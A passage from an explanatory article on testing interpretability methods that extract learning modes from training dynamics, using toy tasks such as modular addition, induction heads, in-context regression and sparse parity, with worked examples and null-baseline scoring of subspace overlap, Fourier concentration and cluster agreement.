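# Testing methods that extract learning modes on toy models with known mechanisms

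## What is a learning mode, and why test the methods that extract one on toy models?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, researchers usually take a trained network and look for the parts that carry out a particular computation. They use a smaller group of methods to study the learning itself. With these methods, they track how the outputs change as the weights change, and look for a few patterns of change that account for most of what the network has learned.

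A learning mode is one such pattern. It is a direction or a group that a researcher extracts from gradients, saved copies of the weights or losses, in the hope of capturing one unit of what the network learned. The researcher then describes it by its effect on outputs. The idea predates today's models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point to early work on deep linear networks (networks with no nonlinear step between layers), which learn separate patterns in the correlation between inputs and targets at different rates, usually the strongest pattern first. Ordinary networks are nonlinear, and such exact results are rare for them, so researchers have to test whether an extracted mode corresponds to anything the network computes. A natural place to do this is a small "toy" network whose mechanism they already know.

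### Gradients, kernels and components in a small example

A toy network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, takes an input x = (x₁, x₂) and computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Training uses three inputs, A = (2, 1), B = (2, −1) and C = (0, 1), with targets 3, 1 and 1. Both weights start at 0, and setting both to 1 would fit all three targets exactly.

The per-sample loss measures the error on one input, here half the squared difference between output and target. Its gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent adds up the gradients of all samples and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.1, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.80, 0.30), then to (0.96, 0.51), then to (0.99, 0.66). A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. The losses at these four checkpoints are as follows.

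| Input | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.500 | 0.605 | 0.162 | 0.064 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.084 | 0.053 |
| C | 0.500 | 0.245 | 0.120 | 0.059 |
| Mean | 1.833 | 0.298 | 0.122 | 0.059 |

The mean loss falls at every step, although the loss on B nearly doubles between steps 1 and 2. So even here, the mean doesn't show everything that happens to individual samples.

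The Jacobian describes how the outputs, rather than the losses, change with the weights. It has one row per input and one column per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the output on that input changes with that weight. In this example, its rows are the inputs themselves. The inner products between all pairs of rows form a 3 × 3 table, the kernel, with rows (5, 3, 1), (3, 5, −1) and (1, −1, 1). Each entry of the kernel measures how strongly a correction on one input moves the output on another. Raising the output on A also raises the output on B because their entry is 3, but raising the output on either B or C lowers the other because their entry is −1.

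An eigenvector of a table like this is a list of numbers that multiplication by the table merely rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The kernel has three:

- (0.71, 0.71, 0), with eigenvalue 8: the outputs on A and B move together and C stays put.
- (0.58, −0.58, 0.58), with eigenvalue 3: A and C move one way and B the other.
- (0.41, −0.41, −0.82), with eigenvalue 0: no change of the two weights can produce this pattern.

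The eigenvalue also sets the speed of learning. At each step the remaining error shrinks to 20% of its size along the pattern with eigenvalue 8, but only to 70% along the pattern with eigenvalue 3.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a cloud of points spreads out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Applied to the four checkpoints above, it gives a first component of about (0.86, 0.51), which mixes both weights and accounts for 97% of the spread. In the kernel, by contrast, moving w₁ alone produces the pattern with eigenvalue 8, and moving w₂ alone produces the pattern with eigenvalue 3. Both methods are reasonable and both calculations are correct, but they extract different modes from the same three steps of training because PCA summarises where the weights travelled, whereas the kernel summarises what a small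 change of weights would do to the outputs.

### Three families of methods

Kernel methods apply the eigenvector calculation to real networks. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) computes the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK), which is the same table of inner products for an actual network with all its weights. The method takes one checkpoint and a set of inputs and returns eigenvectors, each with one score per input. Its motivation is the theoretical result that the kernel and the training data together determine the function a network learns if its weights barely move during training. The networks in Lin's experiments do not meet that condition, so Lin presents the use of eigenvectors to find features in them as a conjecture to be tested by experiment.

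Trajectory methods analyze a series of checkpoints. In *Mode Dynamics*, Honarvar (2026) arranges the successive weight changes as the columns of a matrix and applies singular value decomposition. This produces ranked pairs, each consisting of a fixed direction in weight space and a record of how far the weights moved along it in each interval. A direction among thousands or millions of weights is hard to interpret by itself, so Honarvar multiplies it by the Jacobian to obtain its effect on the output for every input. That effect can change during training even though the direction stays fixed. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) analyze outputs instead of weights. They record every checkpoint's outputs on the same 512 input sequences, treat each set of outputs as one point, and apply PCA to the resulting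 curves. Their components are patterns of outputs, with no associated direction in weight space.

Clustering methods return groups of samples. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) hypothesize that networks learn discrete skills, or "quanta", each needed for some samples but not others. If two samples rely on the same module of a network, their loss gradients should point in similar directions. Their method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), therefore groups samples whose gradients have small angles between them. In the example above, the angle at the start of training is 53 degrees between A and B, 63 between A and C, and 117 between B and C, so dividing the samples into two groups would put A with B.

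Michaud and colleagues call a sample monogenic if its loss depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on several. QDG assigns each sample to one group, as if all samples were monogenic, which they consider unrealistic for language. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA). POLCA splits each sample's change in loss during training among chosen directions in weight space, then clusters the resulting curves separately for each direction. A sample that needs two skills can then appear in two groups if learning those skills moves the weights in different directions.

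### Functional and representation-level descriptions

All three families describe learning functionally, by which outputs or losses change together across inputs. A representation-level description instead names parts of the network or patterns in its internal activity, usually individual neurons, attention heads, or sparse features. Attention heads move information between positions in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Sparse features are directions in the internal activity that an auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, identifies by rebuilding that activity from a few elements at a time. A functional statement such as "the outputs on A and B rise together while the output on C doesn't change" remains true whatever arrangement of neurons produces the change, so it doesn't show where in the network the change occurs. Honarvar acknowledges this limit and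 presents trajectory modes as a complement to the study of activations.

*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the functional view reveals structure that representation-level tools cannot. Xu studied small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, which works with remainders after division by a fixed number. The main directions of weight change did not belong to particular attention heads, did not produce a simple pattern in the activations, and shared no more sparse features than random directions did. But when Xu mapped which pairs of input numbers each direction disturbed most, the map for addition followed a regular wave over the remainders (a Fourier mode). Xu calls this a "category mismatch" because the structure is a function over inputs, while the tools are designed to detect heads or features.

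The experiments support only part of this, namely that the directions in which the weights move during training need not line up with individual heads or sparse features. The functional description itself begins from a representation, because Xu measures the disturbance in the network's internal activity, not in its outputs, and reduces it to a single size per input pair. More importantly, Xu notes that earlier analysis of trained weights had already found Fourier structure at the same frequencies, so representation-level work could have found the mechanism.

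Results from language models also suggest that the two kinds of description overlap. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, grouped pieces of text by how the attention heads of a small language model respond when a given next word gets slightly more weight in the training data. They found 510 interpretable clusters, and half of them matched a sparse-autoencoder feature. The features came from a larger model of the same series, so the unmatched half is weak evidence that sparse autoencoders miss anything. (The word "mode" has a different meaning in that work. It refers to a pattern in the text itself, which exists whether or not a model learns it.)

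### Why a known answer is necessary

A singular value decomposition returns directions for any matrix, and spectral clustering, the algorithm inside QDG, returns as many groups as its user requests. Getting output therefore doesn't show that either method worked. When Michaud and colleagues applied QDG to a language model, they requested 400 clusters and judged them by reading their contents. Many, though not all, seemed coherent. A reader can tell whether a cluster makes sense, but not whether the network handles its members with one mechanism, or how many skills the method missed. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) write in *InterpBench* that interpretability methods in general are hard to validate when the true algorithm is unknown.

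A known answer makes it possible to count a method's hits and misses, but some hits are false positives. In the two-weight example, the kernel depends only on the inputs, so its leading eigenvector groups A with B before training starts, whatever the targets are. If the correct answer had been defined as "A and B belong together", the method would have passed before the model had learned anything. A null baseline guards against this. It is the score the method would get if the mechanism were absent or the directions were random. Barez and colleagues recommend such comparisons for interpretability methods in general, with random directions and ordinary principal components among the baselines.

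Known answers come from two sources, and the first is the data. A researcher can plant a set of skills by building a dataset in which each sample requires a particular computation, and keep the labels hidden from the method under test. Michaud and colleagues' test task, multitask sparse parity, works this way. Each sample belongs to one of many subtasks, and each subtask asks whether the number of ones among a few particular bits is odd or even. With planted labels, the researcher can score the method's output instead of relying on a vague impression that it looks coherent. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) describes ten training runs on random mixtures of planted skills, which produced a history of 1,200 losses for each validation sample. Clustering the samples by these histories recovered the skill labels with 61.0% accuracy.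 The best alternative, clustering them by the trained model's internal representations, reached 38.4%.

The other source is the trained network. For some tasks, researchers have reverse-engineered the algorithm that the weights implement; modular addition is the best-known case. Planted labels show which samples belong together, so they can grade a clustering, but they don't describe how the network computes its output. A reverse-engineered algorithm also specifies the intermediate quantities, so it can grade a direction or a list of scores as well. However, it is only as reliable as the analysis behind it, and it has been established only for the network the researchers analysed. Barez and colleagues caution that an explanation validated at one checkpoint may fail at another checkpoint of the same run.

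Researchers can also write an algorithm into the weights. A program called Tracr converts short programs into transformers that execute them, and Gupta and colleagues train networks to follow a circuit chosen in advance. These networks are useful for testing methods that examine a finished model, but less useful for testing methods that extract learning modes, because Tracr's transformers have no training history and steering a network towards a chosen circuit shapes its history. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) adds that findings on Tracr's transformers may not carry over to naturally trained ones.

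The tests in the literature mostly use ordinary training on modular arithmetic, induction (continuing a repeated sequence), in-context linear regression, sparse parity and multi-digit addition. A network trained on any of these tasks may not solve it in the expected way. Lin compares two architectures trained on the same modular addition problem. A simple feedforward network uses waves of every available frequency, whereas a transformer uses only a few frequencies, which vary with the random starting weights. The solution can also change within one training run. Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on regression problems drawn from a fixed list, for which the most accurate strategy is to memorise the list. With lists of intermediate length, the networks first approached a general method that ignores the list, and only later specialised to it.

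If a method does not recover a planted skill, the method may have failed, or the network may never have learned that skill as a separate unit. Telling these cases apart requires other evidence about the network, such as the loss on each subtask or an analysis of the weights.

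## What mechanisms are known in the standard test tasks?

What researchers know about the solutions differs between the standard test tasks. For modular addition, they can write down working weights and compare them with trained ones. For induction, they know which attention heads take part and what each contributes. For in-context linear regression, they know only the ideal outputs, and for sparse parity, they know which samples require the same computation. The conclusions a test can support about a learning mode depend on which kind of knowledge is available.

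### Modular addition

In modular addition, the task is to add two numbers a and b and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number p. With p = 7, the sum 3 + 5 = 8 gives 1. There are only p² pairs, so a researcher can train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. Networks trained this way often show grokking, where test accuracy stays low long after the network fits its training pairs and then jumps.

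The network usually receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 at the number's position and 0s elsewhere. This input doesn't indicate that 3 and 4 are neighbours. The network outputs p scores (logits), one for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the prediction.

The known solutions use waves. A Fourier mode is the cosine or sine of 2πka/p, where the frequency k is the number of full waves that fit between 0 and p. For odd p there are (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies, so p = 7 has three. At frequency 1, with w = 2π/7, the numbers 3 and 5 become

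- cos 3w = −0.90 and sin 3w = 0.43
- cos 5w = −0.22 and sin 5w = −0.97

The standard addition formulas combine them:

- cos 8w = cos 3w · cos 5w − sin 3w · sin 5w = 0.62
- sin 8w = sin 3w · cos 5w + cos 3w · sin 5w = 0.78

The values cos 8w and sin 8w equal cos w and sin w, because 8 steps and 1 step end at the same place on a circle of 7 points, so the remainder needs no separate calculation. Another trigonometric identity gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(8 − c)) = cos 8w · cos cw + sin 8w · sin cw, which is highest at c = 1.

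| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 only | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequencies 1 and 2 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |
| All three frequencies | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A single frequency ranks the right answer first, but more frequencies widen the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones, which matters more when p is large. With p = 113 and frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right one. Frequency 35 gives that wrong answer −0.990, so when the two waves are added, it scores far below the right answer.

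Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that do this in a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. Each neuron has one frequency k. It receives cos(2πka/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkb/p + φ₂), squares the sum, and contributes to answer c with weight cos(2πkc/p + φ₃). The φs are phases, which shift the waves sideways. Squaring produces the product of the two cosines, which contains a wave in a + b, but it also produces unwanted waves in a − b, 2a and 2b. If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂ in every neuron, the useful terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) are in phase and add up. The unwanted terms keep random phases and largely cancel when there are many neurons. The construction uses every available frequency, as in the last row of the table.

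Ordinary training produces weights close to these. In Gromov's trained networks, the weights are periodic and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clusters around zero. The formula sets each neuron's frequency to its index, which no training run would reproduce, so *To grok or not to grok* (2023) restates it to let frequencies be assigned freely to neurons. The formula fits the more common ReLU neurons, which replace negative inputs with zero, less closely. According to *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), their input weights look more like square waves than cosines, and hand-built ReLU networks are also more accurate with square waves. A square wave of frequency k contains weaker waves at 3k, 5k and so on, so a mode extracted from a ReLU network could contain these extra frequencies and still be correct.

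In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found the same trigonometry in a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. The network first converts each number into an embedding, a list of 128 adjustable values. The embeddings supply the sines and cosines, the attention heads and neurons combine them into waves in a + b, and the output weights carry out the final step. The network relied on five of the 56 available frequencies.

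Both the weights and interventions provide evidence for this mechanism. The map from neurons to outputs consists almost entirely of ten directions, one sine and one cosine for each of the five frequencies. Five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) account for 95% of the variance in the outputs. Nanda and colleagues found that the loss rose sharply when they deleted any one of the five frequencies from the outputs, and fell by 70% when they deleted everything except the five. They repeated the analysis on four runs that differed only in their random seed.

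| Run | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

No frequency occurs in more than two of the five runs, so each network needs its own answer key.

In the main run, the network had memorised its training pairs by about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The Fourier circuit formed between then and epoch 9,400, while the test loss barely moved. Test accuracy jumped afterwards, as weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) removed what the network had memorised. A method that analyses checkpoints correctly should detect Fourier structure well before the jump.

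McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, show that a feedforward network with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learns all the frequencies, while adding trainable embeddings or extra hidden layers reduces the number to a handful. The choice between a feedforward network and a transformer therefore doesn't determine how many frequencies appear, though Lin's comparison might suggest that it does. They also prove that a number of random frequencies proportional to the logarithm of p is enough to separate right from wrong answers clearly. They do not know why training switches from many frequencies to few.

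The right kind of wave depends on the task. Modular multiplication seemed to require a dense mixture of frequencies when it was analysed with the waves suited to addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead used waves suited to multiplication, which advance by a fixed angle each time the input is multiplied by a fixed number. In this analysis, a transformer trained on products modulo 113 uses a sparse set of waves, as with addition. A mode that matches no ordinary Fourier mode may therefore still belong to the circuit.

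### Clock, pizza and majority vote

Knowing the frequencies does not settle how a network combines its two inputs. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two ways. The "clock" adds the two angles, as in the worked example above. It has to multiply sines and cosines, which attention can do. The "pizza" averages the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can read the answer from the line. This requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The two give different scores:

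- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the length of the averaged vector, which shrinks as the two points move apart. With p = 7 and frequency 1, the sums 4 + 4, 0 + 1, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1 mod 7, and the clock gives that answer a score of 1.00 each time. The pizza gives it 1.00, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22. A pizza network needs several circles so that pairs with a low score on one circle get a higher score on another.

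Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with p = 59. In a network with constant attention, they isolated one circle at a time and found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula. In a network with ordinary attention, the correct answer's score did not depend on a − b in the way the pizza formula predicts. At intermediate attention strengths, networks showed one pattern or the other, depending also on their width. Many other accurate networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the fully accurate one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones, had embeddings that passed a strict test for circular structure. These networks came from a sweep that weakened attention by varying amounts, so the percentages do not apply to standard training, but they are still a good reason to check that a network contains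 the Fourier circuit before grading anything against it.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute whether the clock occurs at all. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention, which should already contain the added angles in a clock network. They instead found the pizza's averaged points in networks with either kind of attention, including the clock and pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had published. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. This is strong evidence against the claim that attention does the multiplying, but a single shared mechanism would still have to explain the measured difference in outputs.

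*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how networks with one hidden layer produce a reliable answer from individually unreliable neurons. He and colleagues trained 512 ReLU neurons on all pairs for p = 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and its output phase was twice its input phase. This phase alignment is Gromov's condition for a network that treats both inputs alike. Within each frequency, the phases spread evenly around the circle. Each neuron contributes the right signal plus errors that depend on its phase, but these errors cancel in the sum. He and colleagues call this majority voting.

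The vote is not perfect. In their idealised calculation with squaring neurons, the score for answer c is proportional to

−1 + (p/2)·[c = a + b] + (p/4)·[c = 2a] + (p/4)·[c = 2b],

where each bracket equals 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the right answer 1 gets 2.5, the false candidates 6 and 3 get 0.75, and the others get −1. Larger weights stretch these gaps until the network assigns nearly all probability to the right answer. The calculation also applies reasonably well to ReLU networks: when He and colleagues replaced ReLU by squaring in an already trained network, accuracy stayed at 100%.

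They also explain why the frequencies vary between runs. At the start of training, every neuron contains a random mixture of all frequencies. Within each neuron, the frequency that starts out large and with nearly aligned phases grows fastest and crowds out the rest. The proof assumes small starting weights and neurons that square their input. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same concentration on single frequencies, phase alignment and spread of phases in a generalised form of modular addition.

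A learning mode with the right frequency counts as a match however the dispute about clocks and pizzas is resolved, because every account of the circular solutions has the same frequencies in the input and output weights. A test that looks for the added angles at a particular place inside the network is much harder to justify.

### Induction

In an induction task, the network reads a sequence of tokens (the units of text a language model processes) and has to continue a pattern that occurred earlier. Given K T B R K, it should predict T, because T followed K the first time. If the tokens are random, knowing which tokens usually follow each other doesn't help, so the network can only use the sequence itself.

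*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a circuit of two attention heads in successive layers:

1. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of T now also carries the information "preceded by K".
2. At the second K, an induction head looks for a position that carries "preceded by K". It finds T and raises the score of T as the next token.

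The order matters because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, T and the second K have no information in common at the start, so the second head would have nothing to match without the first. This fits the finding that induction heads appear in two-layer attention-only transformers but not in one-layer ones.

The evidence for the two-head account of induction is good in small models. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which removing induction heads from an attention-only model damaged its ability to learn from context, as well as circuit analysis that traces the dependence on previous-token heads. In larger models, the account is incomplete. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that disabling the five clearest induction heads in each of several language models removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the models' gain on repeated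 random text. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing eight previous-token heads from a model with a billion parameters reduced its accuracy on synthetic induction from 4.05% to zero, while removing comparable random heads did no harm. This supports the dependence on previous-token heads, but only weakly, because the starting accuracy was so low.

Induction heads form abruptly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) held parts of a network's internal activity fixed throughout training and identified three subcircuits whose interaction produces the sudden change. A method that returns several modes around the transition may therefore be right. Learning the circuit should improve predictions where the current token has occurred before and leave predictions on the first pass through a random sequence unchanged. Any functional method can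 use this pattern, since it appears in the network's outputs.

### In-context linear regression

Here each sequence is a small regression problem. The network receives pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, followed by a new x, and predicts the matching y. Within one sequence, every y equals t · x plus random noise of variance σ², where t is a hidden list of coefficients called the task. The training sequences use a fixed list of M tasks, t₁ to t_M, which the researcher draws in advance from a standard normal distribution.

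Statistics provides two reference predictors. Both estimate t from the pairs seen so far and multiply the estimate by the new x. Ridge regression ignores the list and assumes that any t from the normal distribution is possible. With the observed inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the observed outputs in a vector y, its estimate is

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. The discrete minimum mean squared error predictor (dMMSE) assumes that t is on the list. It averages the listed tasks, with more weight on those that fit the observed pairs:

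t̂ = Σₘ qₘtₘ, with qₘ proportional to exp(−Σᵢ(yᵢ − tₘ · xᵢ)² / 2σ²).

For example, suppose that x is a single number, the list contains only the slopes 1 and −1, and σ² is 0.25. After the single pair x = 1, y = 0.5, ridge regression estimates a slope of 0.5/1.25 = 0.40. dMMSE gives the slope 1 a weight of 98% and estimates a slope of 0.96. For a new input x = 2, ridge regression therefore predicts 0.80 and dMMSE predicts 1.93. If the true slope is 0.5, which is not on the list, the ridge estimate approaches 0.5 as more examples are added, while the dMMSE estimate approaches 1, the nearest slope on the list.

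Each predictor is optimal under its own assumption, so both are exact standards for what a network should output, but they don't describe the circuit that computes it. A network could match ridge regression's outputs by inverting a matrix, by improving a first guess in small steps, or by some other method. Researchers can therefore use the difference between the two predictors on the same sequences to grade a pattern of outputs directly, but not an attention head or a direction in weight space.

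As the list's length M grows, the list comes to resemble the normal distribution it was drawn from, and dMMSE approaches ridge regression. With a very long list, we can no longer use the test to distinguish a network that follows dMMSE from one that follows ridge regression.

### Multitask sparse parity

For multitask sparse parity, Michaud and colleagues build each input from a string of control bits and a string of random task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and its position identifies the subtask. Each subtask has its own fixed subset of the task bits, and the answer is the parity of that subset (1 for odd, 0 for even).

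A small version has three control bits and six task bits. Suppose subtask 1 uses task bits 1, 3 and 4, and subtask 2 uses task bits 2, 3 and 6. The input is 010 followed by 101101. The control bits select subtask 2, whose task bits are 0, 1 and 1. They contain two ones, so the answer is 0. If the control bits were 100 instead, they would select subtask 1, whose task bits are 1, 1 and 1, and the answer would be 1.

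The main experiments use 500 subtasks and 100 task bits, so each input has 600 bits. Each parity uses three task bits. Subtask i occurs with probability proportional to i^−(α+1), with α = 0.4. The first subtask is about 25 times as frequent as the tenth and about 6,000 times as frequent as the last. In a batch of 20,000 samples, roughly 6,900 belong to subtask 1, and subtask 500 appears about once.

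Parity is a useful choice because someone who knows only two of the three relevant bits still has just an even chance of guessing the answer. So in the feedforward networks that Michaud and colleagues trained, the loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped, usually earlier for frequent subtasks than for rare ones, while the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly. The separate drops are the best evidence that the networks learned the planted skills one by one.

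The planted labels do not guarantee that the network has a separate module for each subtask. Two random subsets of three bits out of 100 share at least one bit about 9% of the time, and nothing prevents a network from using the same neurons for several subtasks. The control bits in the input also identify the subtask before any learning takes place. Every sample needs exactly one parity, so the dataset is purely monogenic. In three-digit addition, by contrast, a single sum can require several digit additions and carries.

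## How is a match between an extracted mode and a known mechanism scored?

The three families of methods return different kinds of output, so no single score suits all of them. Every score needs its own null baseline, which depends on how the researcher picked the mode. For example, the best of fifty random directions will usually resemble a known mechanism more closely than a single random direction does.

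### Overlap between subspaces

The simplest test compares one eigenvector with one known pattern. Both are lists with one number per input, so a researcher can scale them to length 1 and take the absolute value of their inner product (the cosine of the angle between them). But if the cosine and sine waves of one frequency have the same eigenvalue, every mixture of the two is an equally valid eigenvector. The method may then return the wave halfway between them, which is a perfect wave of the right frequency but has a similarity of only 0.71 to each.

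Comparing whole subspaces avoids this problem. A subspace contains all mixtures of a set of directions, and an orthonormal basis describes it by directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. If u₁, …, u_k is such a basis for the extracted modes and v₁, …, v_m is one for the mechanism, their overlap is

S = Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)².

The overlap S is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles, and equals the smaller of k and m if one contains the other. The halfway wave now scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the maximum for a single direction. If both subspaces are spanned by axes from one common set, S is the number of axes they share, as *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) shows. Some researchers divide S by the smaller dimension so that a perfect score is always 1, as in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026).

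The chance value takes three steps to derive:

1. A random direction of length 1 in N dimensions has N squared components that add up to 1. No component is special, so each averages 1/N.
2. If m of the axes span the mechanism's subspace, the squared components along them add up to m/N on average.
3. The extracted subspace has k basis directions. Averages add even when the directions depend on each other, so the expected overlap is km/N.

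*GCPO* (2026) uses the same argument to set a chance level for weight updates in language models. Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025) prove in *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* that, for two subspaces of equal dimension k, the overlap divided by k averages exactly k/N.

Lin's feedforward network for addition modulo 29 has 29² = 841 input pairs, so each eigenvector has 841 entries. A sharp drop in the eigenvalues, called a spectral cliff, marks off a block of 56 eigenvectors. A family of Fourier modes, such as all waves in a, has 28 directions, a cosine and a sine for each of 14 frequencies. The overlap expected by chance between the block and one family is 56 × 28/841 = 1.86 out of a possible 28. Lin's controls with random vectors gave 1.83 and 1.80, and a single random draw typically varies by about 0.06, so the controls agree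 with the formula.

For Lin's transformer, comparing five eigenvectors with four waves should give a score of 5 × 4/841 = 0.024 by chance, but the reported controls lie between 0.14 and 0.16. The square root of 0.024 is 0.15, so Lin may have left these controls unsquared. Such an error would not change the conclusion, since the matching scores are above 3.8 out of 4.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the extracted subspace could point anywhere in the 841 dimensions. Suppose the form of the kernel, rather than anything learned, restricts a block to functions of a plus functions of b. These functions have only 57 dimensions: the constant, 28 waves in a and 28 waves in b. A random block of 56 directions within them has an expected overlap of 56 × 28/57 = 27.5 with the 28 waves in a, so chance alone would produce a nearly perfect score.

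Large ratios to chance can also mislead, because the chance overlap, km/N, is tiny when N is large. Fernandez and colleagues compared the largest weights of an image classifier with the directions in which its loss curves most steeply. The overlap was up to about 1,000 times chance, but they concede that it may be small in absolute terms. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a language model's "persona" subspaces in different domains have an overlap of 0.513 out of 1, about 657 times chance. The same calculation for writing style gave a higher overlap, 0.801. An overlap well above chance shows that two subspaces are related, but showing that the relation is specific requires a comparison with other plausible subspaces.

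### Fourier concentration

For modular tasks, a researcher can also ask whether a mode consists mainly of one wave. Xu takes the map of how strongly a direction disturbs each input pair and averages it over all pairs with the same sum modulo 97. This gives 97 numbers, which a Fourier transform splits into 48 frequencies. If P_k is the power at frequency k (the squared cosine part plus the squared sine part), the Fourier concentration is

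F = max P_k / (P₁ + P₂ + … + P₄₈).

Xu compares F with a uniform value of 2/97, or about 0.021, which is roughly each frequency's share when all have equal power. But F is the share of the *strongest* frequency, which is higher than this even for noise, because noise never spreads its power perfectly evenly.

The simplest model of noise is white noise, in which the 97 numbers are independent draws from one normal distribution. The power at each frequency then follows an exponential distribution, as *Significance Tests for Periodogram Peaks* (2007) explains. The expected maximum follows from an analogy with n light bulbs whose lifetimes are exponential with mean 1. The first bulb fails after 1/n on average, the second 1/(n − 1) later, and so on, so the last one fails after

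Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

The lifetimes add up to n on average, so the longest accounts for an expected share of Hₙ/n. Dividing the two averages is valid here because the shares are independent of the total. *The Broken Stick Project* (CrowdMath, 2018) derives the same formula for the longest piece of a stick broken at random into n pieces.

In pure noise, the strongest of 48 frequencies has on average 4.459/48 = 0.093 of the power, about four and a half times the uniform share. With p = 7 there are only three frequencies, and the strongest has 61% on average. High concentration is therefore weak evidence when p is very small.

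A test must also account for how far noise can push the maximum above its average. *Testing for unspecified periodicities in binary time series* (Schmidtke and Vetter, 2024) gives an approximation from Fisher's 1929 solution. With q frequencies, white noise produces a concentration of at least x with probability close to q(1 − x)^(q−1). For q = 48, the 5% threshold is 0.136. A concentration of 0.12 is almost six times the uniform value, but white noise reaches it about 12% of the time. Xu's highest value for addition, 0.40, is far beyond what white noise can explain. If a researcher tries five ways of grouping the inputs and reports the best, the 5% threshold rises to about 0.165.

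White noise is the simplest null, but others are more demanding. A disturbance that varies smoothly with the sum has most of its power at low frequencies, even if the network has no Fourier circuit. In a network that already computes with waves, even a random change to the weights may disturb the outputs in a wavelike pattern. Repeating the measurement for random weight directions in the same network would account for this.

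Xu's test for shared sparse features shows how much the choice of null can matter. Xu listed the 20 of 512 features that each direction disturbed most, then divided the number of features two lists shared by the number of distinct features across both. Two random lists of 20 would score about 0.02, but random weight directions in the real network scored between 0.30 and 0.83 on average, depending on the task. The observed scores of 0.25 to 0.60 are therefore well above the null of random lists but unremarkable compared with random directions.

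### Agreement between clusters and planted skills

A clustering can go wrong by splitting a skill across clusters or by merging several skills into one. Homogeneity and completeness measure these errors separately, using entropy, H, the average uncertainty about a label:

- homogeneity = 1 − H(skill | cluster) / H(skill)
- completeness = 1 − H(cluster | skill) / H(cluster)

Homogeneity is 1 if every cluster contains a single skill. Completeness is 1 if every skill stays in a single cluster.

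The adjusted Rand index combines the two errors by counting pairs of samples. Let T be the number of all pairs, A the number with the same skill, B the number in the same cluster, and O the number with both in common. A random clustering with the same cluster sizes would give O an expected value of E = AB/T, and the index is

(O − E) / ((A + B)/2 − E).

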